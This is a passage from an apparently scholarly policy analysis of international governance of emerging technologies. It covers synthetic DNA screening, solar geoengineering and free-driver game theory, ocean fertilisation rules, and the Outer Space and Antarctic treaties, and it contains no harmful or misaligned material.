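In his 2019 study, *Institutional Drift*, Rabitz blamed gaps in knowledge more than conflicting interests. He compared three areas: the safety of modified organisms, biological weapons, and the sharing of profits from genetic resources. He found that the design of institutions mattered little, and recommended larger and more centralised scientific assessments to fill the gaps in knowledge. For gene drives, he also wanted minimum containment standards and a multilateral procedure for approving releases.

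The Cali conference fits this explanation poorly, because the parties chose not to continue an expert process that was producing the knowledge they needed. Some may have thought the process duplicated work elsewhere, since WHO also advises on modified mosquitoes. But conflicting interests now look more important than they did in 2019.

Those interests have changed since the 1990s. Brazil, China and India now have large biotechnology sectors, and some African governments are considering gene drives against malaria. In December 2025 even the EU's negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the rules on modified crops. Under Rabitz's theory, strong rules should become easier to agree on as a technology spreads. In this case, governments became less interested in strong rules because more of them had biotechnology products to sell.

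The Cartagena Protocol also fits poorly with the theory that countries agree on rules more easily before a technology is deployed. Governments negotiated it while sales of modified crops were growing fast, yet it is binding and sets precise deadlines. They have agreed on nothing comparable for gene drives, which nobody has released. In 2000, only a few exporting countries were locked in to modified crops, and the many importers did not need those countries to join. Agreement after deployment may therefore be easier than the theory implies when most countries are still buyers.

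### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can now send genetic material across a border as a data file. Rabitz (2023), in *Biotechnology*, warns that this threatens the promise to share profits fairly, since a company can use a plant's genetic sequence without importing the plant. Sending sequences as data also creates a safety problem, because some companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer supplies, and the Cartagena Protocol covers living organisms but not DNA on its own. In 2002 American researchers announced that they had built an infectious poliovirus using DNA they ordered from a company.

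Gene-synthesis companies wrote the first common rules for screening orders. In November 2009 five companies in the new International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which claimed about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, adopted a joint protocol. Each company compares the ordered sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. If the sequence matches something dangerous, a specialist reviews the order and may ask what it is for. The company can refuse the order and alert the authorities, and it keeps records for years. A mainly European trade association adopted its own code in the same month.

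These companies had good reasons to act first. An attack using DNA from any supplier would have damaged all of them, and a credible code might keep governments from imposing stricter rules. There were few companies, as there had been few laboratories in 1974, and genes were expensive enough that screening added little to the price. The US government followed with guidance in 2010, which was also voluntary.

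There was no international standard for synthetic genes until 2024, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20688-2. It sets requirements for making synthetic genes and checking their quality, and covers the screening of orders and customers. Any company can adopt it without joining the consortium. ISO does not inspect or certify companies, so a buyer who wants proof of compliance has to rely on an outside auditor or the company's word.

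Governments have moved towards making screening compulsory, mostly through proposals and conditions on public money:

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen | In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline |
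| United States | A Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would have the Commerce Department require screening | Binding only if Congress passes it |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for sellers and buyers, published in October 2024 | Voluntary |
| European Union | The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, includes screening duties | Binding only once the Parliament and the member states adopt it |

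The American framework would have worked much like the 1976 National Institutes of Health guidelines. It did not directly require sellers to screen, but a company that did not screen would have lost its federally funded customers. The administration said it wanted stronger screening, but the order to replace the framework left companies unsure what to comply with.

### What a standard achieves when sellers may ignore it

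A voluntary standard is useful to companies that already want to screen. It defines adequate screening, so each company doesn't have to work that out for itself, and customers can use it to compare suppliers. After an accident, a company that had ignored a published standard might find it harder to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. Lawmakers can also make the standard compulsory later by citing it.

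It does much less about a company that sees screening as a cost. Such a company saves on specialists and delivers faster because it never holds up an order for review. As DNA gets cheaper, screening makes up a larger part of the price, so companies that screen are at a growing disadvantage. A purchasing condition like the American one reverses the incentive, but only where customers depend on public money.

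The consortium's market share is also a poor guide to how well screening prevents deliberate misuse. If companies that screen fill 80% of orders, a typical order has an 80% chance of being checked. That figure roughly indicates how often screening will catch a careless researcher or an honest mistake, but a person with bad intentions can seek out a supplier that does not screen.

A national law covering every seller would remove the disadvantage at home, though foreign sellers could still undercut the companies that comply. The country could extend the duty to imports, but customs officers would find a small tube of DNA in the post much harder to control than a shipload of maize. Border controls would also protect the country less, because a pathogen made abroad can still reach its population, whereas refusing a modified crop mostly keeps that crop out of its fields. An importing country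 could therefore get much of what it wanted from the Cartagena Protocol without the main exporters joining, but it can't get the same protection from DNA screening unless nearly all the countries where companies sell DNA require it.

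## When one country or company can act alone: geoengineering

A government that distrusts genetically modified maize can refuse to import it, but it would have no similar way to block the effects of another country's solar geoengineering. If one country slightly reduced the sunlight reaching the Earth to cool itself, it would also cool most other countries and probably change their rainfall, whether or not they had agreed.

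Geoengineering includes two kinds of intervention that raise different problems. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it, for example in trees, rock or the sea. Sunlight reflection, or solar geoengineering, cools the planet but leaves the carbon dioxide in the air. In the best-studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release tiny reflective particles about 20 kilometres up. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did much the same with sulphur and cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C over the following year.

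Carbon removal deals with the cause of warming, but it is slow and most methods are expensive. A country that pays for it shares the benefit with everyone else, so each country has a reason to leave it to others. Reflecting sunlight could start to lower the average temperature within months. But it would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic, and the cooling would be uneven. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) notes that climate models disagree about whether some regions would become wetter or drier.

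### Too much instead of too little

Countries usually do too little to cut emissions because each can benefit from cuts that others pay for, a problem called free riding. Barrett (2008), in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*, argued that reflecting sunlight reverses this problem because one country could afford to do it for the whole world. The difficulty is then deciding who may do it, and how much.

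Barrett argues that a country has reason to act alone if its own benefit is greater than the entire cost. He cites an estimate that climate change would cost the United States about $82 billion in total, or roughly $2.5 billion a year at an interest rate of 3%. If sunlight reflection prevented all of that damage for $1 billion a year, the United States would gain even if nobody else contributed. At $8 billion a year, it would lose by acting alone, but a group of countries whose combined benefits exceeded $8 billion a year could share the cost. Most later estimates of climate damage are much higher, so more countries would probably have reason to act alone today.

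Cost matters a great deal to this argument, and published estimates rest on different assumptions. Barrett reports one by the economist William Nordhaus and another by a group led by the physicist Edward Teller. Weitzman's *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015) uses a figure based on an engineering study by McClellan and colleagues. The most recent estimate comes from Stardust, an American-Israeli start-up developing its own particles, as reported in Último Segundo's *Empresa quer resfriar a Terra usando casca de ovo* (2026).

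| Estimate | Cost per year | What it would buy | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 1994 | About $8 billion | Offsetting all greenhouse gas emissions of the time | Costs from a 1992 American expert panel |
| Teller and colleagues, 2003 | $1 billion | Offsetting the warming effect of rising greenhouse gases by 2100 | Engineered particles, which need less material |
| McClellan and colleagues, 2012 | About $8 billion | Offsetting the warming projected for this century | Delivery at high altitude, most likely by specially modified aircraft |
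| Stardust, 2026 | About $10 billion | About 0.5°C of cooling | Nearly a million tonnes of particles a year, each lasting about a year |

The figures are not adjusted for inflation. David Keith, a physicist who has worked on geoengineering for decades, considered Teller's estimate optimistic. Stardust has an interest in a low figure because it hopes to sell the technology, but its estimate works out at $20 billion a year per degree, close to the $18 billion that the aviation specialist Wake Smith calculated for sulphur in 2020. More than two dozen governments spend over $10 billion a year on their armed forces.

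These sums cover only the cost of putting particles in the sky. A government that did this against its neighbours' wishes would have other costs, such as protecting the aircraft and paying compensation for a failed monsoon.

### Five countries and one temperature

Weitzman calls such a country a "free driver", an actor that can cheaply impose its preferred level of an activity on everyone. He assumes that any country can add cooling at no cost and that nobody can remove it. The country that wants the most cooling then sets the level for all.

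Suppose five countries of equal size want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. Each country's loss is the square of the distance between what it wants and what it gets, so a large miss counts for much more than a small one. If cooling is below 1.5 degrees, the fifth country adds particles until it reaches 1.5, and the others can do nothing about it. The fifth country then loses nothing, while the other four lose 2.25, 1.69, 1.21 and 0.81, a total of 5.96.

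| Cooling | How the countries arrive at it | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They all obey a ban | 2.81 |
| 0.2 | They vote, and an increase needs three-quarters of the votes | 1.93 |
| 0.54 | They agree on the average preference | 1.35 |
| 1.5 | The fifth country acts alone | 5.96 |

In this example, a complete ban does less than half as much harm as letting the country that wants the most geoengineering decide. When losses are squared, the total loss is smallest if the level of geoengineering is set at the countries' average preference.

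The table uses Weitzman's proposed voting rule. A world assembly would need three-quarters of the votes to raise the level of cooling, but only a quarter to lower it. Four of the five countries would accept a rise from 0 to 0.2, but only three want 0.4, so the level stays at 0.2. Weitzman made the rule cautious because he thinks too much cooling is more dangerous than too little.

Unlike the measure in the table, his own measure of loss gives each degree of excess cooling three times the weight of a missing degree and does not square the distances. For the same five countries, the loss is then 3.6 if the fifth acts alone, 0.625 under the voting rule and 0.675 under a ban, which makes the ban almost as good as the best possible level. The appeal of a ban therefore depends heavily on how much worse one thinks overshooting is than undershooting.

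Weitzman admits that the proposal is almost surely naive, since states have rarely agreed to be bound by international votes. The fifth country would be especially reluctant, because it would get 0.2 degrees from the assembly but could have 1.5 without it. It would also bear 1.69 of the total loss of 1.93 under the voting rule. If it is a hot, poor country where people are dying in heatwaves, the rule would protect everyone except the people in most danger. Weitzman also suggests weighting votes by population, which would allow India and China together to block any increase.

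### What could stop a free driver

Weitzman's result depends on other countries being unable to undo the cooling. They might be able to, for instance by releasing powerful greenhouse gases that break down quickly. Barrett raises the possibility of "geoengineering wars", in which countries that gain from a warmer climate heat the planet while others cool it. If undoing the cooling were free, Weitzman's model would have no stable outcome. A later model by Daniel Heyen, Joshua Horton and Juan Moreno-Cruz found that the ability to counteract cooling could push countries into either a wasteful contest or an agreement. No country has this ability yet, and most would probably find ordinary pressure easier to use.

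Weitzman writes that a country with a medium-sized economy could cool the planet "if unopposed", but some countries would almost certainly object. Delivering a million tonnes of particles a year would take 50,000 flights at 20 tonnes each, or about 137 a day. Other governments would see the flights, and could respond with trade sanctions or threaten the airfields. In the example, the fifth country loses 0.92 at the average preference and nothing if it acts alone, so a penalty worth more than 0.92 would deter it. The other four would together lose an extra 5.53 if it went ahead, so they would have reason to punish it, or to pay it to accept the compromise. But each of the four would prefer that the others bear the cost of sanctions, so the free-rider problem returns in enforcement. A major nuclear power would also be much harder to deter than a medium-sized country.

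The free driver would also have to keep injecting particles for a long time, because they fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays in the air much longer. Weitzman's rough rule is that 70% of the increase in carbon dioxide would remain a century after all emissions had stopped. If a country cooled the planet for decades and then stopped, most of the warming it had offset would return within a few years, much faster than people or ecosystems could adapt.

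The climatologist Michael MacCracken doubted that a coalition would keep paying for something with no visible benefit. Barrett replied that stopping would bring the warming back quickly, so any country with a reason to start would have at least as good a reason to continue. His reply works for a government that calculates its interests and can still act on them, but less well for one that loses a war or runs out of money. In that case, other countries could take over the flights to protect themselves. Barrett also accepts that a promise to use sunlight reflection only temporarily may not be believable, because countries will have less reason to cut emissions if it works well.

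For these reasons, a lone free driver is less likely than it would seem from the cost figures. A great power or a small coalition, neither of which would be easy to stop, is a more realistic danger than a single medium-sized state.

### A treaty about hostile weather

The Environmental Modification Convention, the only treaty written specifically about deliberate changes to the environment, concerns war. Between 1967 and 1972 the United States seeded clouds over Indochina to lengthen the rainy season and turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud. Journalists exposed the programme, and the US Senate called for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1975, and the UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 1976. It took effect in 1978 and has fewer than 80 parties.

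The convention forbids military or other hostile use of environmental modification against another party if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Under the definitions its negotiators recorded, widespread effects cover several hundred square kilometres and long-lasting ones persist for months, or about a season. A programme to cool the planet would easily pass both thresholds.

Cooling the planet would be legal under the Environmental Modification Convention unless it was hostile. The convention expressly protects peaceful uses, so a government that cooled the planet to save its own harvests would not break the rule even if a neighbour's rains failed. The convention could apply to a country that cooled or heated the climate to hurt a rival, but the rival would have to prove intent. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, as under the Biological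 Weapons Convention.

The two superpowers gave up little, because cloud seeding had been of doubtful military value in Vietnam and neither had a better weather weapon. Their agreement restrained a technology early, but it was one they didn't much want, and the agreement didn't cover the kind of geoengineering that governments now discuss.

### Iron in the ocean

States have gone further in regulating ocean fertilisation, a form of carbon removal. Adding iron to some parts of the sea makes plankton bloom and absorb carbon dioxide, and some of the carbon may sink when the plankton die. A small company can afford the ship and iron needed to try it, although a single release has little effect on the climate. The main worry is damage to marine life.

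In 2007 an American company, Planktos, announced that it would release iron into the ocean near the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits. It soon ran out of money, but governments responded in 2008 with two decisions, neither of them legally binding. In May the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to allow ocean fertilisation until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, except in small studies in coastal waters, and not to let those studies be used to sell carbon offsets. In October the parties to the London Convention and the London Protocol, two treaties on dumping at sea, agreed that ocean fertilisation should be allowed only for legitimate scientific research.

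Publicly funded scientists took the new rules seriously. In early 2009 the German government suspended an Indian-German experiment in the Southern Ocean and let it continue only after further reviews. Little carbon sank because small animals ate much of the resulting algal bloom.

In July 2012 Russ George, the former head of Planktos, helped a company owned by a village on Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off western Canada, to release about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific. The villagers had invested around C$2.5 million and hoped to revive their salmon fishery and sell carbon credits. Canadian officials searched the company's offices the following year, but there is no public record of a prosecution.

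In October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would turn the rule into binding law. It would forbid ocean fertilisation except for legitimate research with a permit, and would let the parties add other marine methods to the list later. To enter into force, it needs acceptance by two-thirds of the protocol's more than 50 parties, but by 2023 only about six had accepted it. Governments wrote the amendment within 15 months of the Haida Gwaii release, but seem to have lost interest once no similar releases followed.

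The parties have continued to write guidance instead. In October 2026 they adopted frameworks for assessing research into three methods of removing carbon: ocean fertilisation, adding alkaline substances to seawater, and sinking plant matter (PortNews, *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods*, 2026). A government can use the frameworks to decide whether a project is real research and whether its risks are acceptable. Researchers must arrange peer review, consult the people affected and report their results openly. The frameworks do not cover marine cloud brightening, which would spray sea salt into low clouds to make them reflect more sunlight.

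The ocean rules have probably discouraged scientists and investors who care about their reputations. They were also easier to write than rules on the stratosphere would be, because a ship sails from a port and under a flag, and a government is responsible for each. The rules still depend on those governments being willing to enforce them.

### Sunlight at the United Nations

In 2010 the parties to the biodiversity convention extended their request from ocean fertilisation to all climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity. Roguski (2026) reproduces the key paragraph in a campaigning blog post, *Conference Of the Parties #17 of the Convention On Biological Diversity*. The parties asked governments to ensure that no such activity takes place "until there is an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities" and until governments have considered the risks. Small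 studies in a controlled setting are exempt if scientists need the data and have assessed the environmental effects beforehand.

Campaigners often call this a de facto moratorium. But the decision only invites governments to consider the guidance, and the United States does not belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity. The parties have since reaffirmed the paragraph, including in 2024. The convention's list of scientific topics decided in October 2026 includes marine and coastal biodiversity but has no separate entry for geoengineering.

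Attempts to start a wider discussion have failed at the UN Environment Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. In 2019 Switzerland and several other countries proposed that the UN Environment Programme assess geoengineering technologies and how to govern them. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition, and the sponsors withdrew the text. In 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert group on sunlight reflection alone. Much of the resistance came from African and other developing countries that wanted stricter language. Many of them feared that an expert group would make the technology seem acceptable. The sponsors withdrew that text too, and in November 2026 Lazard still counted two proposals, neither adopted.

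In 2019 and 2024, some governments opposed a study because it might lead to restrictions, and others because it might lead to use. Rabitz's theory predicts shallow rules at this stage, but governments could not even agree to collect information, which might have made stronger rules possible later. States could perhaps invoke the ozone treaties against sulphur that damages the ozone layer, but those treaties would not help them decide how much cooling to allow.

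### Balloons, bans and a start-up

In 2022 Make Sunsets, a tiny American company, launched two balloons containing sulphur dioxide from Baja California in Mexico without asking the government for permission. In January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, citing the lack of notice and the 2010 biodiversity decision. The company moved its launches to the United States, where a 1971 law requires people who modify the weather to report it but not to get federal permission. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) describes how Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" to pay for the balloons.

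The launches have no measurable effect on the climate. If each balloon carried two kilograms, it would take 500 million launches a year to match the weight of the particles Stardust proposes. But Mexico's reaction shows that the 2010 decision can have some force when a national government chooses to rely on it.

Some American states have also banned the release of substances to change the weather or sunlight, including Tennessee in 2024 and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. The laws cover ordinary cloud seeding too, and many of their supporters believe the false theory that aircraft already spray chemicals on the population. A national or state ban can keep experiments out of local airspace, but it can't block the effects of a programme elsewhere, which is why an international rule would matter.

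Stardust is a more serious venture. Its founders include two physicists who used to work for the Israeli government, and it has raised $75 million since 2023. Its particles are made of silica or silica-coated calcium carbonate, which the company expects to do less damage than sulphur. According to Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, the company wants governments as customers. It does not plan to cool the planet itself.

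Stardust could not pay for a global programme itself, but it matters because a government without much expertise might one day be able to buy the particles, delivery system and monitoring as a package. That would increase the number of potential free drivers. Investors would also have a reason to lobby for deployment. According to Último Segundo, Keith, who supports research, told CNN that Stardust was greatly exaggerating its confidence that its particles are safer than sulphur. He also said that secret technology and a profit motive conflict with the openness such research needs. Stardust could address the concern about secrecy by publishing its data, but the financial interest would be harder to remove.

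### A non-use agreement or governed research

In January 2022 a group of academics proposed a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, and hundreds of researchers have since signed their open letter. They want governments to deny public funding for developing the technology, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents, and oppose both its deployment and its consideration as a policy option in international bodies. They would still allow ordinary climate research. In 2023 African environment ministers also called for a global mechanism for non-use.

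The supporters argue that the world has no fair way to decide on a global temperature and is unlikely to create one. They also argue that research would make later use of the technology harder to avoid, and that governments could use the prospect of cheap cooling as an excuse to delay emission cuts. Small experiments may also fail to answer the most important question. The Oxford physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert told CNN that they cannot show how the climate would respond on a planetary scale.

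Many supporters of research accept that sunlight reflection may never be wise, but argue that governments will face decisions about it anyway. Trish Lavery of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that a country that never intends to use the technology may still want to know how another country's programme would affect it. Keith goes further in *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026), saying that 25 years of work have found few significant new risks and that the harms look small compared with the benefits. He limits this claim to modest cooling balanced between the two hemispheres. A country acting alone might not keep that balance, and models suggest that cooling only the north could bring drought to the Sahel.

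Barrett doubts that countries could keep a promise never to use the technology, because the reasons to develop it are strong and the reasons to cut emissions are weak. To make this disagreement more precise, suppose in the numerical example that a failed ban and a failed compromise both end with the fifth country acting alone. With squared losses, the compromise at 0.54 is the better choice only if it is at least 68% as likely to hold as the ban. If the ban had a 60% chance of holding, the compromise would need about a 41% chance. People who agree on the science could still disagree about these chances.

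Simulations provide a little evidence on how hard a compromise would be. The British research agency ARIA has a £56.8 million programme on the science and governance of climate cooling. Its *Who decides?* (2026) describes three simulated crises in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other actors. None of the three groups agreed on a framework. Participants cared more about sovereignty and strategic rivalry than about the climate, and often overlooked the scientists in the room. Players representing states also exploited the unclear line between research and deployment to protect experiments at home. Three games with volunteers are weak evidence about real diplomacy, but that last tactic supports a central worry of the non-use campaign.

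A ban on public funding for research does not stop private companies. If universities withdraw while Stardust continues, the company selling the particles will know the most about them. Scientists have already cancelled or suspended several public experiments. Harvard researchers gave up a planned balloon experiment in 2024, three years after Indigenous Saami leaders and environmental groups objected to a test flight in Sweden. The non-use proposal would also ban companies from experimenting outdoors, but only in countries that adopted it.

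The field is growing anyway. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October 2026 for a three-day summit on climate intervention and remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. A binding non-use agreement would be easier to reach before governments start buying the technology, but the failed talks of 2024 give little reason to expect one soon.

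A narrower arrangement may be easier to achieve. Governments could require public notice of every outdoor release, set a low limit on its size, and make companies publish what their particles contain. The size limit would reduce the ambiguity that players exploited in the simulations. Governments could also pay for shared monitoring of the stratosphere. In one scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), a country is accused of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can check the accusation. A full-scale programme would be visible, but the preparations might look like ordinary aviation or chemistry, and a false accusation could be almost as dangerous as a real programme. Countries would need this monitoring as much to enforce a ban as to supervise research.

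## Agreements made before use: outer space, Antarctica and blinding lasers

Governments have not agreed even on a study of solar geoengineering, but in a few other fields they accepted binding rules before the weapon or industry existed. The Outer Space Treaty is the best-known example. Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, argues that it should encourage people who want early rules for AI, because two hostile superpowers agreed on it at a time she considers at least as dangerous as the present. How much it should encourage them depends on why the superpowers agreed.

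### From Sputnik to the treaty of 1967

In early 1957, the United States proposed international checks on tests of space objects. The Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile, did not accept, according to *Outer Space Treaty*, an American government history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Over the next few years both sides proposed keeping weapons out of space, but the Soviet Union would agree only if the Americans also gave up the foreign bases where they kept shorter-range missiles.

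Both countries meanwhile exploded nuclear weapons in space. The physicist Nicholas Christofilos had suggested that a nuclear explosion at high altitude would trap electrons in the Earth's magnetic field, where they could disable incoming missiles, and the United States tested the idea in 1958. According to Buono's *The Province of All Mankind* (2025), a history of American space diplomacy, the United States carried out five nuclear tests in space, and the Soviet Union four in 1961 and 1962.

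The largest test, Starfish Prime, took place about 400 kilometres above the Pacific on 9 July 1962, with a yield of 1.4 megatons. It knocked out hundreds of streetlamps in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. The electrons it released stayed in orbit and damaged at least six satellites, including Britain's first, a Soviet one and several American ones. President Kennedy, who had promised to put a man on the Moon, asked his officials whether further tests might make the journey impossible.

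In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect without inspections.

The negotiators handled nuclear weapons in orbit separately. In 1962 Canada proposed a ban that would not have to wait for general disarmament. American officials first recommended opposing it because it did not provide for inspections. Kennedy asked whether a declaration, with each side monitoring the other, might still serve American interests. He chose that option in October, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that the Soviets could use the time to build an orbital weapon in secret.

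At first the Soviets still insisted that the foreign bases be removed. The Cuban missile crisis, in the same month, gave both governments a stronger reason to pursue arms control, and in September 1963 the Soviet foreign minister dropped the condition. Mexico had already submitted a full draft treaty that June, according to a timeline by Black, Khan and Young. But the superpowers settled for Resolution 1884, the non-binding request that the UN General Assembly adopted in October.

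They returned to the idea of a treaty because people might soon land on the Moon. A Soviet probe made the first soft landing there in early 1966, and an American one soon followed. According to Buono, State Department lawyers worried that astronauts might arrive before any binding rule prohibited territorial claims. President Johnson proposed a treaty in May, and talks opened in July. The chief American negotiator estimated that the American and Soviet delegations already agreed on about 80% of the content at that point. This was partly because both had copied from earlier texts on space and Antarctica.

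Two disputes delayed agreement on the rest of the Outer Space Treaty. The Americans wanted full access at all times to any installation on the Moon. The Soviets wanted every country that hosted a satellite-tracking station for one party to offer the same to all the others. The Soviets eventually gave up their demand for equal access to tracking stations, and the Americans accepted visits on the Moon "on a basis of reciprocity" and with advance notice. The Americans conceded little by this, because nobody had a base on the Moon to inspect.

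### Duties and gaps

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to appropriate space or any celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, occupation or any other means. Article IV forbids them to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies, and it reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes. Article VI makes states responsible for their private operators. Under Article VII, a state that launches an object is liable for the damage it does to another party, and Article IX requires consultation before an activity that could harmfully interfere with other countries' work.

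The drafters seem to have expected that some private organisations would be able to afford space exploration, although Harding writes that they never did. Article VI suggests as much, and Telstar, one of the satellites that Starfish Prime damaged, belonged to the telephone company AT&T. Harding's other claim, that the drafters did not expect space technology to become so cheap, is more plausible.

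Article IV also has large gaps. As Mercado points out in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, it does not explicitly forbid nuclear weapons from passing through space on their way to a target, and "weapon of mass destruction" has no universally accepted definition. The treaty is usually read as allowing conventional weapons in orbit, though the Arms Control Association notes that some analysts think its emphasis on peaceful purposes could rule out all weapons. India's delegation called the omission of conventional weapons "disastrous" during the negotiations. Article IV is about placing weapons in space, so a state can build an orbital bomb on the ground without violating it.

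Two days before the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile designed to enter orbit and drop its warhead before completing a circuit. Such a missile could approach the United States from the south, avoiding the early-warning radars in the north. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said publicly that this did not violate the treaty because the missile did not make a full orbit, although some officials at NASA and the State Department disagreed. The test missiles carried no nuclear warheads. The Soviets stopped testing in 1971, but Buono cites a Russian military report from 1991 that attributed the slowdown to America's weak missile defences, which left little need for the weapon. The case is therefore weak evidence that the treaty restrained the Soviets.

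### Why the superpowers agreed

Many historians think that the superpowers hardly wanted the orbital weapons they gave up, and there is good evidence for this from before the negotiations. In 1955 the US National Security Council judged that a satellite would "always be a poor choice" for attacking targets on Earth. In 1962 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said that putting nuclear weapons in orbit was not a rational military strategy for the foreseeable future. Missiles on land and in submarines were cheaper and more accurate.

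But military opinion was divided. The Joint Chiefs thought orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles, and the economist Thomas Schelling argued that they might strengthen deterrence by making a surprise attack less likely to succeed. The Soviet Union began three programmes to build its partial-orbit missile. Governments also buy weapons of doubtful value when they think a rival will, so low value cannot fully explain the agreement.

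Fear of a Soviet lead gave American officials reasons both for and against restraint. Gilpatric thought an American programme would be the strongest possible stimulus to a Soviet one, and the US arms control agency warned of an endless series of weapons and countermeasures. The Joint Chiefs were just as afraid but concluded that the United States should keep its options open. Such fear helps an agreement when each side doubts that it can stay ahead. This was truer of the Moon, where neither country could be sure of landing first and a ban on territorial claims would protect whichever lost the race.

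The two powers were close enough in space that each would give up about as much under a ban, and no other country could launch anything comparable. They were less evenly matched in nuclear weapons. In 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his scientists that the Soviet Union lagged behind in testing. The powers' similar position in space probably does more to explain how quickly they reached an agreement than why they wanted one.

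Monitoring is a weaker explanation than it first seems. According to FAS, the United States judged that its tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit, but those systems could not see what was inside a satellite. During the Senate's hearings in 1967, the Pentagon official Cyrus Vance admitted that the Soviet Union could put a small number of nuclear weapons in orbit without American knowledge, but said that so few would not be a significant threat. The monitoring was therefore good enough mainly because only a large violation would have mattered.

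Both sides also kept what they valued most. The Soviet Union had called spy satellites a violation of its sovereignty until 1963, by which time it had useful ones of its own. Buono considers its silent acceptance of them the Americans' biggest gain. He also gives weight to public anger over Starfish Prime and to an older belief that space should be peaceful. These made the treaty hard to oppose, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to none. But they would probably not have been enough if either government had badly wanted bombs in orbit.

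### A Russian nuclear weapon against satellites

In February 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and American officials later said it would carry a nuclear device. President Vladimir Putin replied that Russia opposed nuclear weapons in space. That April the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to affirm the duty in Article IV and to call on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Thirteen of the 15 members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution.

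The draft went slightly further than the treaty because it also covered development. Russia said it objected because the draft did not cover all weapons in space. India had made a similar argument in 1966. Russia and China proposed an amendment along those lines, which got seven of the nine votes it needed. The veto did not change Russia's obligations under the treaty, but it blocked a fairly easy way of reassuring other countries.

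The accusations have since become more specific. In November 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). German media reported the same month that Russia had assembled a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, several years earlier and could launch it within 60 days. They also reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service and military share this assessment (Zoria, 2026, *Washington warned of a Russian nuclear satellite in 2024*). The Kremlin dismissed the reports. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, said he saw no evidence that Russia was putting anything nuclear in orbit (quoted in Cole, 2026, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*).

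Origo's *Putyin új fegyvere az egész világot térdre kényszerítheti* (2026) reports that developing the weapon would breach the treaty, but under the wording of Article IV, only launching it would. Origo also mentions a version that Russia would fire from the ground, which Article IV might not cover if it never entered orbit. The 1963 test ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions in space, though the United States has long interpreted it as not applying in war.

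Whatever Russia is building, the reasoning of 1967 no longer holds. Orbital bombs looked pointless then because missiles could already destroy cities. There were also few satellites to attack, but Cole counts more than 13,000 in low orbit today. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) argues that Russia sees destroying American satellites as part of its wider plan for nuclear war. Russia has far fewer satellites than the United States, so it would lose less if both countries' satellites failed. Vance's reassurance about a few undetected bombs is out of date because one weapon would now be enough to do serious damage.

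Better monitoring could help. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua (2026) describes a proposal by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to use small inspection satellites to detect warheads. At heights of roughly 1,800 to 3,700 kilometres, natural radiation contains fast protons, which knock neutrons out of heavy metals such as the uranium in a warhead. The researchers calculate that one inspection satellite flying four kilometres from a suspect satellite could identify a warhead with more than 99% confidence in about a week, and that ten would need 15 hours. The method is untested in orbit and works only if the suspect satellite is at the right height, but it would not require Russia's permission.

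### Antarctica

The space treaty's drafters took several ideas from the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces had fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own.

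Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty set this dispute aside. No country gives up a claim by joining, and none has to recognise anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no country can make a new claim or strengthen an existing one by anything it does there. A government could therefore tell its voters that it had conceded nothing, and it had less reason to build a base just to support its claim.

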